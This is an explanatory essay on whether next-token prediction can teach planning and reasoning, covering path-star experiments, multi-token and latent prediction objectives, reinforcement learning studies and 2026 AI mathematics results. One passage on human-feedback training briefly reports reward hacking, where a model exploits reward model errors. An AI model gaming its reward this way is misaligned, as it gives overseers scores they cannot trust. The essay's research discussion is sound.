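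Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with fiction. In their example, Bob turns on his friend Alex, and the reader later learns that Bob was a double agent who failed on purpose. The writer has to decide that Bob is a double agent before writing the betrayal. In the training text, the betrayal comes before the explanation, so a model could learn to explain events that have already happened without learning to plan the explanation in advance. They conjecture that it would write arbitrary twists and then contrive explanations for them.

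They didn't test this or try very large models, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation.

### How fragile the failure is

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) argues that the puzzle's design may be more responsible for the failures than next-token prediction. Frydenlund first removed some incidental difficulties by training small transformers on up to 100 million freshly generated graphs, using no spare labels, and putting the question before the list of connections. The models still failed, even on graphs with only nine nodes.

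Several modest changes then made small graphs learnable, including hiding or replacing some of the revealed nodes, mixing arms of different lengths in training, and training on branching trees before testing on path-star graphs.

The most informative change was to replace the goal in the prompt with a random node from the correct arm. In the example above, the prompt would sometimes give 9 instead of 4, which puts the first node only one lookup away. The models could still use the shortcut of copying every later node, but they learned to solve small graphs, including when the prompt gave only the goal. So copying doesn't by itself stop a model from learning to read backwards. Training on the original puzzle fails because every example requires the full chain of lookups, so the model never gets easier examples to start from.

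This result was fragile. Under conditions closer to the original ones, with a fixed set of examples and 100 labels, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. None of the methods kept working as the graphs grew, and the largest graphs Frydenlund tried had only five arms or paths of length 15. Frydenlund notes that Saparov and colleagues found the same limit with more varied graphs.

Frydenlund concludes that the conjecture about more complex tasks is unfounded, or at least extremely limited. I think that is too strong, because Frydenlund didn't test stories either. But the experiments show that the failure depends on an unusually uniform set of examples, and real text is rarely so uniform.

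Model size also matters. *Looking beyond the next token* trained existing Llama models on 200,000 path-star examples. With plain next-token training, the 1-billion-parameter model did no better than guessing on any graph shape tested. The 3-billion-parameter model solved graphs with two or five arms and a path length of 5, but it still did no better than guessing when there were 20 arms or the path length was 10.

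### Writing the steps out first

The obvious fix is to have the model write the path backwards and then forwards (4 9 3 7, then 7 3 9 4). Each new node then takes one lookup or one copy, and models learn this easily. The theorems about chains of thought lead us to expect this, but they assume that the training text contains the steps.

Training with less helpful intermediate steps often fails. In one of Frydenlund's experiments, the models first had to list the nodes of the correct arm in any order. Listing them in reverse would have made the task trivial, but the models didn't learn to do this and succeeded only on some small graphs. In another experiment, they had to list the first and last node of every arm in pairs. They identified both sets of nodes correctly but couldn't match them up, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task.

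To match the pairs, a model only has to follow each arm to its end within a single pass, without choosing between arms. Frydenlund therefore argues that the puzzle is hard because the model must reconstruct an arm, and that this has little to do with planning. But the distinction is slight, because planning without writing out the steps largely consists of following consequences in this way.

Even when the steps are correct and complete, some ways of writing them are easier to learn than others. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, trained a small transformer to find the path with the lowest total edge weight across a graph with up to seven layers of nodes. The model had to write out a search before giving its answer. Without a written search, a model trained on about 340,000 graphs did badly on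 larger ones.

The researchers compared an efficient search with an inefficient one. The efficient search finds the shortest route to every node in one layer before moving on to the next, and took 33 steps on average. The inefficient search is depth-first. It follows one route as far as it can, then goes back and corrects its earlier results whenever it finds a shorter route to a node. It took 58 steps.

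Models trained on the inefficient depth-first searches were more accurate on new graphs than models trained on the efficient ones. They were more accurate even when both groups trained on the same number of tokens, which meant the depth-first models saw about a third fewer graphs. Length alone didn't explain the difference, because writing every step of the efficient search twice made accuracy slightly worse. Models trained on a search that picked its next step at random were the least accurate, although those searches were also longer than the efficient ones.

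Alberghi and colleagues attribute the advantage to predictability. A depth-first search usually continues the route just written, and models trained on such searches gave higher probabilities to their next tokens.

The researchers may have widened the gap by randomising the order of steps that extended equally long routes. Between two layers of six nodes, with 60% of the possible connections present, the efficient layer-by-layer search has about 22 steps to do in random order. A depth-first search usually picks from the three or four connections that extend its current route. So even a perfect predictor often could not predict the efficient search's next step with certainty. A fixed order within each layer might make that search easier to learn.

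Random choices in the training data can also cause problems during generation. Alberghi and colleagues trained one model on efficient searches that ignored steps at random and redid them later. When the model always chose the most probable token, it got stuck repeating itself, wrote 231 steps on average and found the best route 18% of the time. When it sampled from its probabilities, it wrote 74 steps and succeeded 81% of the time, so its most probable output greatly understated what it had learned.

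### Predicting several tokens ahead

When nobody has written out the helpful steps, another option is to change what the model predicts during training. In multi-token prediction, which Gloeckle and colleagues proposed in 2024, extra output layers predict tokens further ahead from the same hidden state. If the model predicts N tokens at each position, the loss is:

L = −Σₜ Σₙ₌₁ᴺ log P(xₜ₊ₙ | x₁ … xₜ)

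With N = 1, this is the ordinary loss. In the path-star example with N = 2, the model must predict both 3 and 9 after seeing only 7. It can't get the 9 by looking up which node follows a given 3, so training favours working backwards from the goal. Developers usually drop the extra layers after training, and the model generates text in the ordinary way.

Predicting exact tokens far ahead may be too hard to be a useful lesson, according to Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*. Their alternative, token-order prediction, scores every token in the vocabulary by how soon it next appears. For "Mary had a little lamb", with the model at "Mary" and a window of four tokens, "had" scores 3, "a" scores 2, "little" scores 1 and "lamb" scores 0. A standard function called softmax turns these scores into target weights of 64%, 24%, 9% and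 3%. Write qₜ(v) for the target weight of token v, and sₜ(v) for the weight that the model gives it. The full loss is then:

L = next-token loss − Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) × log sₜ(v)

Zuhri and colleagues compared these objectives on path-star graphs, with 300,000 training examples for each shape:

| Training objective | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
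| Next token | 33.8% | 32.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Next 2 tokens | 100% | 59.0% | 19.6% | 0.1% |
| Next 4 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.5% |
| Next token and token order | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Token order clearly performs best here, but its target doesn't reach as far ahead as its name suggests. Each step further away cuts the target weight by a factor of about 2.7, so even with a very wide window, a token ten places ahead gets a weight of around 0.01%. This range is enough for a short arm, but it helps little with a decision that depends on the next page.

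The gains on ordinary tests were much smaller. Zuhri and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 104 billion tokens of educational web text. Predicting four tokens lowered accuracy on seven of nine standard benchmarks, compared with plain next-token training. Part of that loss may come from removing three layers from the main network, which the researchers did to make room for the extra output layers and keep the comparison fair.

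Token-order prediction did better than plain training on seven of the nine tests. It scored 30.9% against 24.3% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, but most differences were about one percentage point. It did slightly worse on the other two tests, which cover physical and social common sense. Results were mixed after further training on mathematics or code. The token-order model scored 55.6% against 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but 20.4% against 21.7% on MATH, a harder set. It did better on one coding test and worse on another.

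Multi-token prediction can also teach a model things that aren't true. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. Training a very simple model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened its link from A to D, which appears in neither route. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict E from A reinforces the links from A to C and from A to D. A model that plans routes this way could reach the right address by a street that doesn't exist. Similarly, a long argument could reach a correct conclusion through an invalid step.

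### Inserting a subgoal

A simpler approach changes the training text and keeps the network the same. *Looking beyond the next token* copies a piece of the later text to an earlier position, between two special markers. In the path-star example, the training text might become 7 [9] 3 9 4, with the brackets standing for the markers. The model now has to predict 9 before it sees 3, which splits the hard step into two easy ones. It can find 9 with one backward lookup from the goal, then 3 with another.

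Half of the training examples keep their original form. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, except that it doesn't penalise the model for failing to predict the opening marker, because the marker's position is arbitrary.

After this training, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved graphs with 2, 5 and 20 arms at path length 5, even without first writing a subgoal. With two arms and a path length of 10, it still did no better than guessing without a subgoal, but got 91% right when it first wrote its own. The 3-billion-parameter model solved the longer path even without a subgoal.

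The same researchers tried the method on short children's stories, which is about as close as any of this work comes to testing the conjecture about fiction. They had GPT-4 compare stories from the specially trained model with stories from a plainly trained model that got its instructions through examples in the prompt. GPT-4 chose the specially trained model's stories 77% of the time when that model was given a sentence to aim for, but only 40% of the time when it had no set goal. GPT-4's criticisms were mostly about the endings.

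So the training made the model easier to steer towards an ending someone else had chosen, but somewhat worse at writing stories unaided. However, these were simple stories for small children, which a plain model may not need much foresight to write.

### Predicting hidden states

The remaining proposals train the model to predict its own later hidden states. In next-latent prediction, which Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, a small extra network receives the current hidden state and the true next token, and predicts the next hidden state. It can then use its own prediction to go another step. Write hₜ for the true hidden state at position t, ĥₜ for a predicted one, and m for the number of steps. The loss is:

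L = next-token loss + λ₁ × (1/m) Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ distance(hₜ₊ᵢ, ĥₜ₊ᵢ) + λ₂ × (1/m) Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ KL(hₜ₊ᵢ, ĥₜ₊ᵢ)

The KL term measures how much the next-token probabilities computed from the true state differ from those computed from the predicted state. The λs weight each term, and training averages the whole expression over positions.

The extra network has no access to the prompt. In the path-star example, it gets the hidden state at 7, then the nodes 3 and 9, and must predict hidden states that point to the rest of the path. The hidden state at 7 must therefore already contain the upcoming connections. Storing only the arm that leads to the goal takes less room than storing every arm, which is probably why the method encourages the model to work out the right arm early.

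Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model fully achieves this objective, its hidden states summarise everything in the past that is relevant to predicting the future. But the theorem assumes that the model's next-token probabilities are already correct. Training fails to produce correct probabilities on the path-star task, so only the experiments can show whether the method helps there.

In those experiments, the method solved nearly every new graph in three shapes, the largest with seven arms and a path length of 7. The researchers had set m so that the predictions reached the goal. With ordinary text, nobody knows in advance how far ahead the important token lies, so m can't be set this way.

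They also tested the method on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to reach a target using each of the given numbers. For example, it can make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50 by writing 90 × 8 = 720, then 50 − 20 = 30, then 720 ÷ 30 = 24. The first equation is a good choice only because the last one divides its result by 30 to reach the target. Plain next-token training solved 33% of new puzzles. Next-latent prediction solved 55% when predicting one step ahead and 59% when predicting eight steps ahead, but multi-token prediction was close behind, with 57% at eight steps.

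Most calculation errors were in the last equation. When the first equation had made the target unreachable, the model would still write the target after the last equals sign, even though the arithmetic was wrong. This is the path-star failure in a more natural setting. Each line follows easily from the one before, until the last line, which cannot be both correct and equal to the target.

On general language tests, the benefit of next-latent prediction almost disappears. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Next-latent prediction over two steps had an average accuracy of 59.2%, against 58.8% for plain training, and over one step it had no advantage. Next-latent prediction also made the model slightly worse at predicting the next token, raising the average loss on held-out web text by about 0.03 per token. Multi-token prediction raised it a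 little more. However, next-latent prediction made generation up to 3.3 times faster, because the small network can draft several tokens for the main model to check at once.

*Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, August 2026) adds a second level to next-latent prediction. The next-latent method receives the true tokens at every step it predicts, so it still gets some of the help that teacher forcing provides. The new method also summarises the last k hidden states and predicts what that summary will be k tokens later, without seeing the tokens in between. Its loss adds two terms to the three in next-latent prediction: the error in the predicted summary and a second next-token loss from an output layer that uses both levels. Only the ordinary next-token part remains after training.

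Shi and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The models solved 8.8% of them with plain training, 9.2% with multi-token prediction, 10.6% with next-latent prediction and 11.3% with the hierarchical method. The last two differ by about one problem. The hierarchical method's predictions of hidden states also stayed more accurate several steps ahead, but the paper's main experiments don't include the path-star task, so the method's advantage on lookahead is still mostly inferred.

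### Lookahead in ordinary text

A passage of real text can cause the path-star failure only if an early token depends on a later one and the later tokens are easy to predict once the early one is visible. The training data must also contain neither easier versions of the same problem nor written steps that lead to the early token.

The first two conditions are easy to find. To prove that the function 5x is continuous, a mathematician writes "let δ = ε/5" near the beginning, and the reason for the 5 appears a few lines later. Given this δ, the rest is routine algebra. A computer program often begins by naming libraries that it will use a hundred lines later. A research paper states its result in the abstract. In each case, the published order differs from the order in which the author did the work.

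The third condition is much harder to meet. Textbooks contain proofs where the right δ is one step away and others where it is five, and some show the scratch work first. That variety resembles the mixed path lengths that made Frydenlund's graphs learnable. There is also evidence that models can learn to choose "an" because "accountant" is coming. The failure is more likely where the dependence is long, examples are few and the scratch work is missing, as in much research mathematics.

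Ordinary benchmarks give indirect evidence of how much this matters. The new objectives can raise accuracy on the path-star task from chance to nearly 100%, but they usually change scores on general language tests by a point or two, and sometimes lower them. If poor lookahead were a major weakness in everyday language use, we'd expect larger gains.

But many of those tests are multiple-choice, so the model never has to write a long answer whose later steps depend on its first line. Countdown does require this, and the gain there was over 20 percentage points. The models in these comparisons had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have, and the Llama results suggest that greater size alone is enough to solve some of the easier cases.

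## How much comes from prediction and how much from reinforcement learning?

Developers of the leading models have mostly dealt with missing reasoning steps by letting a model write its own and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Since early 2025, researchers have argued about whether this reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason or mainly makes it use what it had already learned from prediction.

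### Scoring a whole output

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several complete outputs for each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ, and a person or program scores them. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe the procedure as guess-and-check, followed by next-token training on the model's own guesses, with each guess weighted by its score. For an output with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is:

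L = −A × Σₜ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The weight A depends on the score of the whole output. When A = 1, the loss is the ordinary next-token loss on text the model wrote itself.

A common way to set A is to subtract the group's average score from each answer's score. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets two right. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight answers are wrong, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

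Every token in an output gets the same weight, so a pointless remark in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Over many outputs, the credit for pointless remarks roughly cancels out, because they are about as common in failures as in successes.

The score can come from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second network (the reward model) learns to give the preferred output a higher score. In the usual version, the reward model's scores r_A and r_B imply a probability that a person prefers A:

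P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Scores of 2 for A and 1 for B imply a 73% chance that the person prefers A. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out that these comparisons are expensive to collect and that a model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, a behavior called reward hacking.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program instead checks the output against a known answer. The checker is harder to exploit, but questions with checkable answers are scarce outside mathematics and programming. It also usually checks only the final answer, so an invalid argument that reaches the right number earns full reward. Proofs are harder to check because they have no final number to compare. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on OpenAI's olympiad model, told Scientific American that an answer may be mostly correct but contain some errors, and that evaluating a proof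 isn't trivial.

After reinforcement learning, the model still writes one token at a time. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) compares the two training loops. Both make some token more likely after the tokens before it. Pretraining does this because the token came next in an existing text, while reinforcement learning does it because an output containing the token scored well. McGoldrick compares a chess program that predicts a grandmaster's next move with one that picks the move most likely to win. Both produce one move at a time, but only the first is making predictions.

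Reinforcement learning changes what the probabilities mean, which matters for lookahead. A base model gives "let δ = ε/5" a high probability if mathematicians tend to write it there. After reinforcement learning, the probability also reflects how often the proof succeeded when the model began it that way.

But a reward can only reinforce what the model writes. In the path-star puzzle with two arms, a model that guesses the first node and copies the rest reaches the goal half the time. The reward shows which arm was right, but the ordinary training examples already showed that, and the model couldn't learn the rule from them. It would have a much better chance if it occasionally wrote out a backward search before answering, because those outputs would succeed nearly every time and training would make them more common.

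### When long solutions are rare

Tsilivis and colleagues studied that dependence using the parity task, with every input bit counting towards the answer. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, a long training example gave the running parity after each bit (1, 1, 0, 1, 1), and a short one gave only the answer, 1. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on inputs of up to 50 bits and varied the share of long examples.

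The model soon solved new inputs perfectly when 75% of the examples were long, but did no better than guessing when 25% were long, even after more than ten million examples. These results are for greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token. The switch from failure to success came when about a third of the examples were long.

The models below that threshold had still learned a lot. When the researchers sampled from the probabilities, a model trained with 25% long examples wrote a correct long solution 25% of the time. The other 75% of its outputs were short guesses that were right half the time, so its overall accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. It had matched the mixture in its training data, as next-token training is meant to do, but it never learned to give the short answer correctly, because that requires working out the parity without intermediate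 steps.

The threshold of a third follows from the first two tokens. Write p for the share of long examples. A long solution begins by copying the first bit, and a short guess happens to match the first bit half the time, so:

P(first token copies the first bit) = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

This is always more than half, so greedy decoding copies the first bit. The model must then either continue or stop:

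P(continue) = 2p/(1 + p)  P(stop) = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

The model is more likely to continue than to stop only if 2p is greater than 1 − p, that is, if p is greater than 1/3. With p = 0.25, it continues with probability 0.4 and stops with probability 0.6. Under greedy decoding, it therefore answers every 50-bit problem by copying the first bit and stopping.

Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning. Accuracy under greedy decoding rose from chance to 100% after training on very few more examples, and the typical output grew from one token to 50. Three reinforcement learning algorithms worked, with rewards for either a correct final answer or a completely correct output. Training was unstable in one case, when they combined an algorithm that kept only successes with very random sampling and a reward for the final answer alone.

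The mechanism is easiest to follow in the algorithm that trains only on correct outputs. If the model with p = 0.25 produces 100 outputs, all 25 long ones are correct, and so are about 37.5 of the 75 short ones. Long outputs therefore make up 40% of the 62.5 that are kept. After training on these, the model writes long solutions 40% of the time, and the next round of filtering raises that to 57%.

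| Round | Long outputs | Correct short outputs | Long share of what survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 37.5% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 57% |
| 3 | 57% | 21% | 73% |
| 4 | 73% | 14% | 84% |

Each round raises the share of long solutions from p to 2p/(1 + p), which doubles the odds of a long solution. The first round takes the share past a third, and greedy decoding goes from useless to perfect. If only one example in 1,000 had been long, nine rounds would have been enough to pass a third.

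The doubling happens because a short guess is right half the time. If short guesses are right with probability g, each round multiplies the odds of a long solution by 1/g. When guessing almost never works, as with the product of two large numbers, one round of filtering leaves almost only long solutions. Filtering favors longer answers only slightly when short ones are usually right. This may partly explain why models trained this way write at such length on mathematics.

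Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result under quite strong assumptions. The model is a chain of simple linear predictors, not a transformer, and it has no built-in way of computing parity in one step. All the long examples are correct. Reinforcement learning keeps only outputs in which every step is right, a stricter test than checking the answer. Under those conditions, the total training needed grows only polynomially with input length, provided that long examples aren't exponentially rare. The theorem gives no guarantee if the pretraining data contains no long solutions.

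In these experiments, too, reinforcement learning depended on what the model had learned in pretraining. In some runs, reinforcement learning began too early in pretraining, and outputs grew longer without becoming correct. The researchers also trained models to multiply numbers, using some examples that showed the school method and others that gave only the answer. With five-digit numbers and the working shown in 25% of examples, greedy accuracy was close to zero after pretraining and rose rapidly under reinforcement learning. With seven-digit numbers and the working shown in only 10%, the model never learned the method in pretraining, so reinforcement learning could not amplify it.

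On the parity task, reinforcement learning seems to have taught the models no new method. It changed how often they used one they already had. Without any further training, someone could sample ten outputs from the 25% model, keep the longest, and get the right answer about 97% of the time.

A further experiment is less clear-cut. Tsilivis and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2 on school word problems, with the reasoning included in only 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained with the reasoning in every example. It then kept improving, and its solutions stopped resembling the ones it had been shown. The researchers suspect that it was drawing on its original pretraining by then.

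### Does reinforcement learning create reasoning or draw it out?

The case that reinforcement learning creates reasoning ability began with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on worked examples of long reasoning. It rewarded the model only for getting the final answer right and following a set format. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's outputs also grew much longer, and it rechecked its work more often.

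DeepSeek also reported that R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, as one might expect from a reward that didn't measure readability. To fix this, DeepSeek started training its later R1 model with a small set of readable worked examples.

R1-Zero shows that a base model plus a reward for right answers can produce long, successful reasoning. But we can't tell from it where the reasoning came from, because the base model had already been trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, including some web pages that contained answers written by other AI models. Only the last stage of training used no worked examples.

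Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, looked for the reasoning in the base models themselves. They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

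pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With one attempt, the reinforcement-trained models did clearly better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. For example, suppose the base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems, while the trained model has a 90% chance on six and no chance on the other four. With one attempt at each, the base model would solve 5% of the problems on average and the trained model 54%. With 100 attempts at each, the base model would solve over 99% on average and the trained model 60%. The actual results suggest that reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but narrowed the range of solutions they tried.

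Lucky guesses complicate the comparison between base models and reinforcement-trained ones. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions and found valid ones among them. They also got similar results on programming tasks, where guessing rarely passes the tests. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) required the reasoning to be right as well as the answer, and used another model as the judge. By this standard, the reinforcement-trained model stayed ahead on recent AIME problems even with many attempts. If the judge is reliable, this measures coherent reasoning better than checking answers alone.

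Someone has to recognise the right answer among hundreds of attempts. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, avoided this problem by changing how they sampled from the base model. They raised the probability of each whole output to the fourth power and rescaled, which strongly favours outputs to which the model already assigns high probability.

Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately, which differs from sharpening the distribution over whole outputs. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which has a single continuation with 40% of the total probability, or with B, which has six continuations with 10% each. Sharpening the first token alone favours B by 84% to 16%, because B's total is 60%. Sharpening whole outputs favours A by 98% to 2%. Whole-output sharpening makes the choice of the first token depend on how well the rest of the answer is likely to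 go, a kind of lookahead that plain generation lacks.

Nobody can list every output, so Karan and Du used an approximation. Their program picks a random point in the draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing probabilities. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the score on a set of 500 competition problems from 49.6% to 74.8%. Reinforcement learning on similar problems reached 78.5%. On a programming test, which the reinforcement learning hadn't covered, the sampling method scored 57.3% and reinforcement learning scored 53.7%. The sampling method used no reward or further training, but it needed several times as many tokens.

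That is probably the best evidence that next-token training had already taught the model to reason. It is less clear how far this applies to training on ordinary text, because Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining included large amounts of mathematics written by other models. It is a base model in the sense that it had only next-token training, but much of its training text was already step-by-step reasoning.

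Studies of self-correction mostly agree that some base models already check and revise their work before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the base model behind R1-Zero would already write "aha" and go back over its work. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two small models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Qwen, which checked its work and backtracked from the start, improved a great deal under reinforcement learning, while Llama, which rarely did either, improved much less. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

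So the outcome of reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the base model already does. Gandhi and colleagues' result also fits the parity experiments, where there had to be some long solutions for reinforcement learning to amplify.

Other results are difficult to explain as amplification alone. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. On some logic puzzles, the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, and the final model succeeded almost every time. However, the starting model had already been trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, so it wasn't a base model.

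Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, had tighter control over what the model knew. They made up functions that rearrange strings of letters and taught a model each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions. The model went on to solve problems with longer combinations than any it had practised. Next-token training on correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. The model learned the individual functions in the earlier training, but it seems to have learned to chain them reliably through reinforcement learning.

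Evidence from larger models points in the same general direction but is less controlled. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports long, log-linear gains from reinforcement learning, meaning that performance improved by roughly the same amount each time training effort was multiplied by a fixed factor. In early 2026, OpenAI tried a model that was still in training on First Proof, a set of mathematics research problems, and it could already solve two. As training continued, it solved at least three more, in OpenAI's estimation, including two within days of each other. If reinforcement learning only moved the model towards a fixed stock of known methods, we might expect the gains to level off quickly, as they did with parity. But slow gains could also come from amplifying rarer and rarer solutions, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of other training.

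Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a solution to be "in" the base model. A language model gives every possible output some probability, so in a trivial sense no output is ever new. But suppose a proof has 12 difficult steps, and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. The probability that it gets the whole proof right is one in a trillion. If reinforcement learning on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the probability for the whole proof rises to 28%. The trained model can then write a complete proof that the base model would almost never produce, even though the base model could already produce each step.

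Most of the evidence fits the view that pretraining supplies the steps and some habits of checking, and reinforcement learning makes them reliable. On this view, that reliability amounts to a new ability over a long enough chain of steps. When a problem takes few steps, as with parity or a school word problem, drawing more samples from the base model can give much of the same benefit.

### Rewarding thoughts that help prediction

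Reinforcement learning needs scores, but most text comes without any. Two groups have tried to solve this by scoring the model's prediction against the actual next token.

Dong and colleagues call their version Reinforcement Pre-Training. The model reads the beginning of a passage, writes a chain of thought about what might come next, then makes a prediction. After "Electric force grows with charge", for example, it might consider several continuations before settling on "size". It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the real text and 0 otherwise. For each position, it writes eight chains of thought, and training makes the ones that led to correct predictions more likely.

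They trained on 4,428 competition problems with solutions, skipping tokens that a small model found easy to predict. On the hardest tokens, the trained model was right 23.8% of the time. The starting model was right 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly, but only 1.4% when it had to think first. Thinking first had greatly reduced accuracy, and reinforcement learning made it slightly helpful instead. The trained model also scored 56.3% on mathematics questions, against 51.2% for the starting model, and it kept its lead after further reinforcement learning on such questions.

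Ordinary next-token training on the same text cut that score to 10.7%, probably because training on terse published solutions damaged the starting model's habit of reasoning at length. That model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had learned the habit from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the drop is weaker evidence against prediction than it appears. Because the model could already reason at length, the experiment also can't show whether Reinforcement Pre-Training would work on a base model. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection.

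Their own method starts from base models and replaces the pass-or-fail reward with a graded one. Write c for the chain of thought and x for the true next token:

reward = log P(x | text so far, c) − log P̄(x | text so far)

P̄ comes from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model that predicts without thinking. If that copy gives the true token a probability of 0.2 and the thought raises it to 0.6, the reward is log 3, or 1.10. If the thought lowers it to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. Training adjusts only the tokens of the thought, so the model improves by producing more useful thoughts.

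Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on a billion tokens of text, rewarding one randomly chosen position in each document. They compared it with ordinary next-token training on the same tokens, and then gave all the versions the same further training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics. The figures are average scores on tests of mathematics and science:

| Extra training | Before the shared further training | After it |
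| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Next-token prediction | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |

RLP uses far more computation per document than next-token prediction, because the model has to write out its thoughts. To make up for this, the researchers gave the next-token version 35 times as much data, and they report that RLP kept its advantage.

RLP raised the average score of a model with 12 billion parameters from 42.8% to 61.3%. Some of that gain probably came from the model learning to think before it answers, which the later stages of training teach anyway. Its score on one science and general-knowledge test rose from 24% to 53%, but its lead over the baseline on that test was under six points after both had received the same further training. On a set of competition problems, RLP at first lowered the score from 71% to 57%.

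Both methods address the problem of missing steps. When a published proof skips steps between two lines, the model practises filling them in, and the next line is used to check whether it succeeded. But the model gets no reward for a thought that sets up an argument three pages later unless that thought also helps it predict the very next token.

These methods also blur the line between prediction and reinforcement learning. The target is still the next token of existing text, but the model has to explore to reach it. If next-token prediction includes methods like these, there is a stronger case that it can teach extended reasoning.

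### The mathematics of late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. According to the conjecture, a wave can stay extremely concentrated only briefly, so at a typical moment it is much less concentrated. Guth, Wang and Zhang had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019.

The new proof covers every dimension. It also settles two other central problems that follow from the conjecture: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which Wang and Zahl had proved in three dimensions the year before. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that the key was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and, the next day, a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

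A month later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved a problem about networks that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. The new algorithm finds one in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. Earlier methods that ran this fast relied on random choices. The best method without them took slightly longer, by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could build. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The researchers verified the work, then simplified and clarified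 it.

Neither result was an isolated success, since OpenAI had released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on 6 October. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt, using an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that an average result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and fully or partly solved roughly 9% of them.

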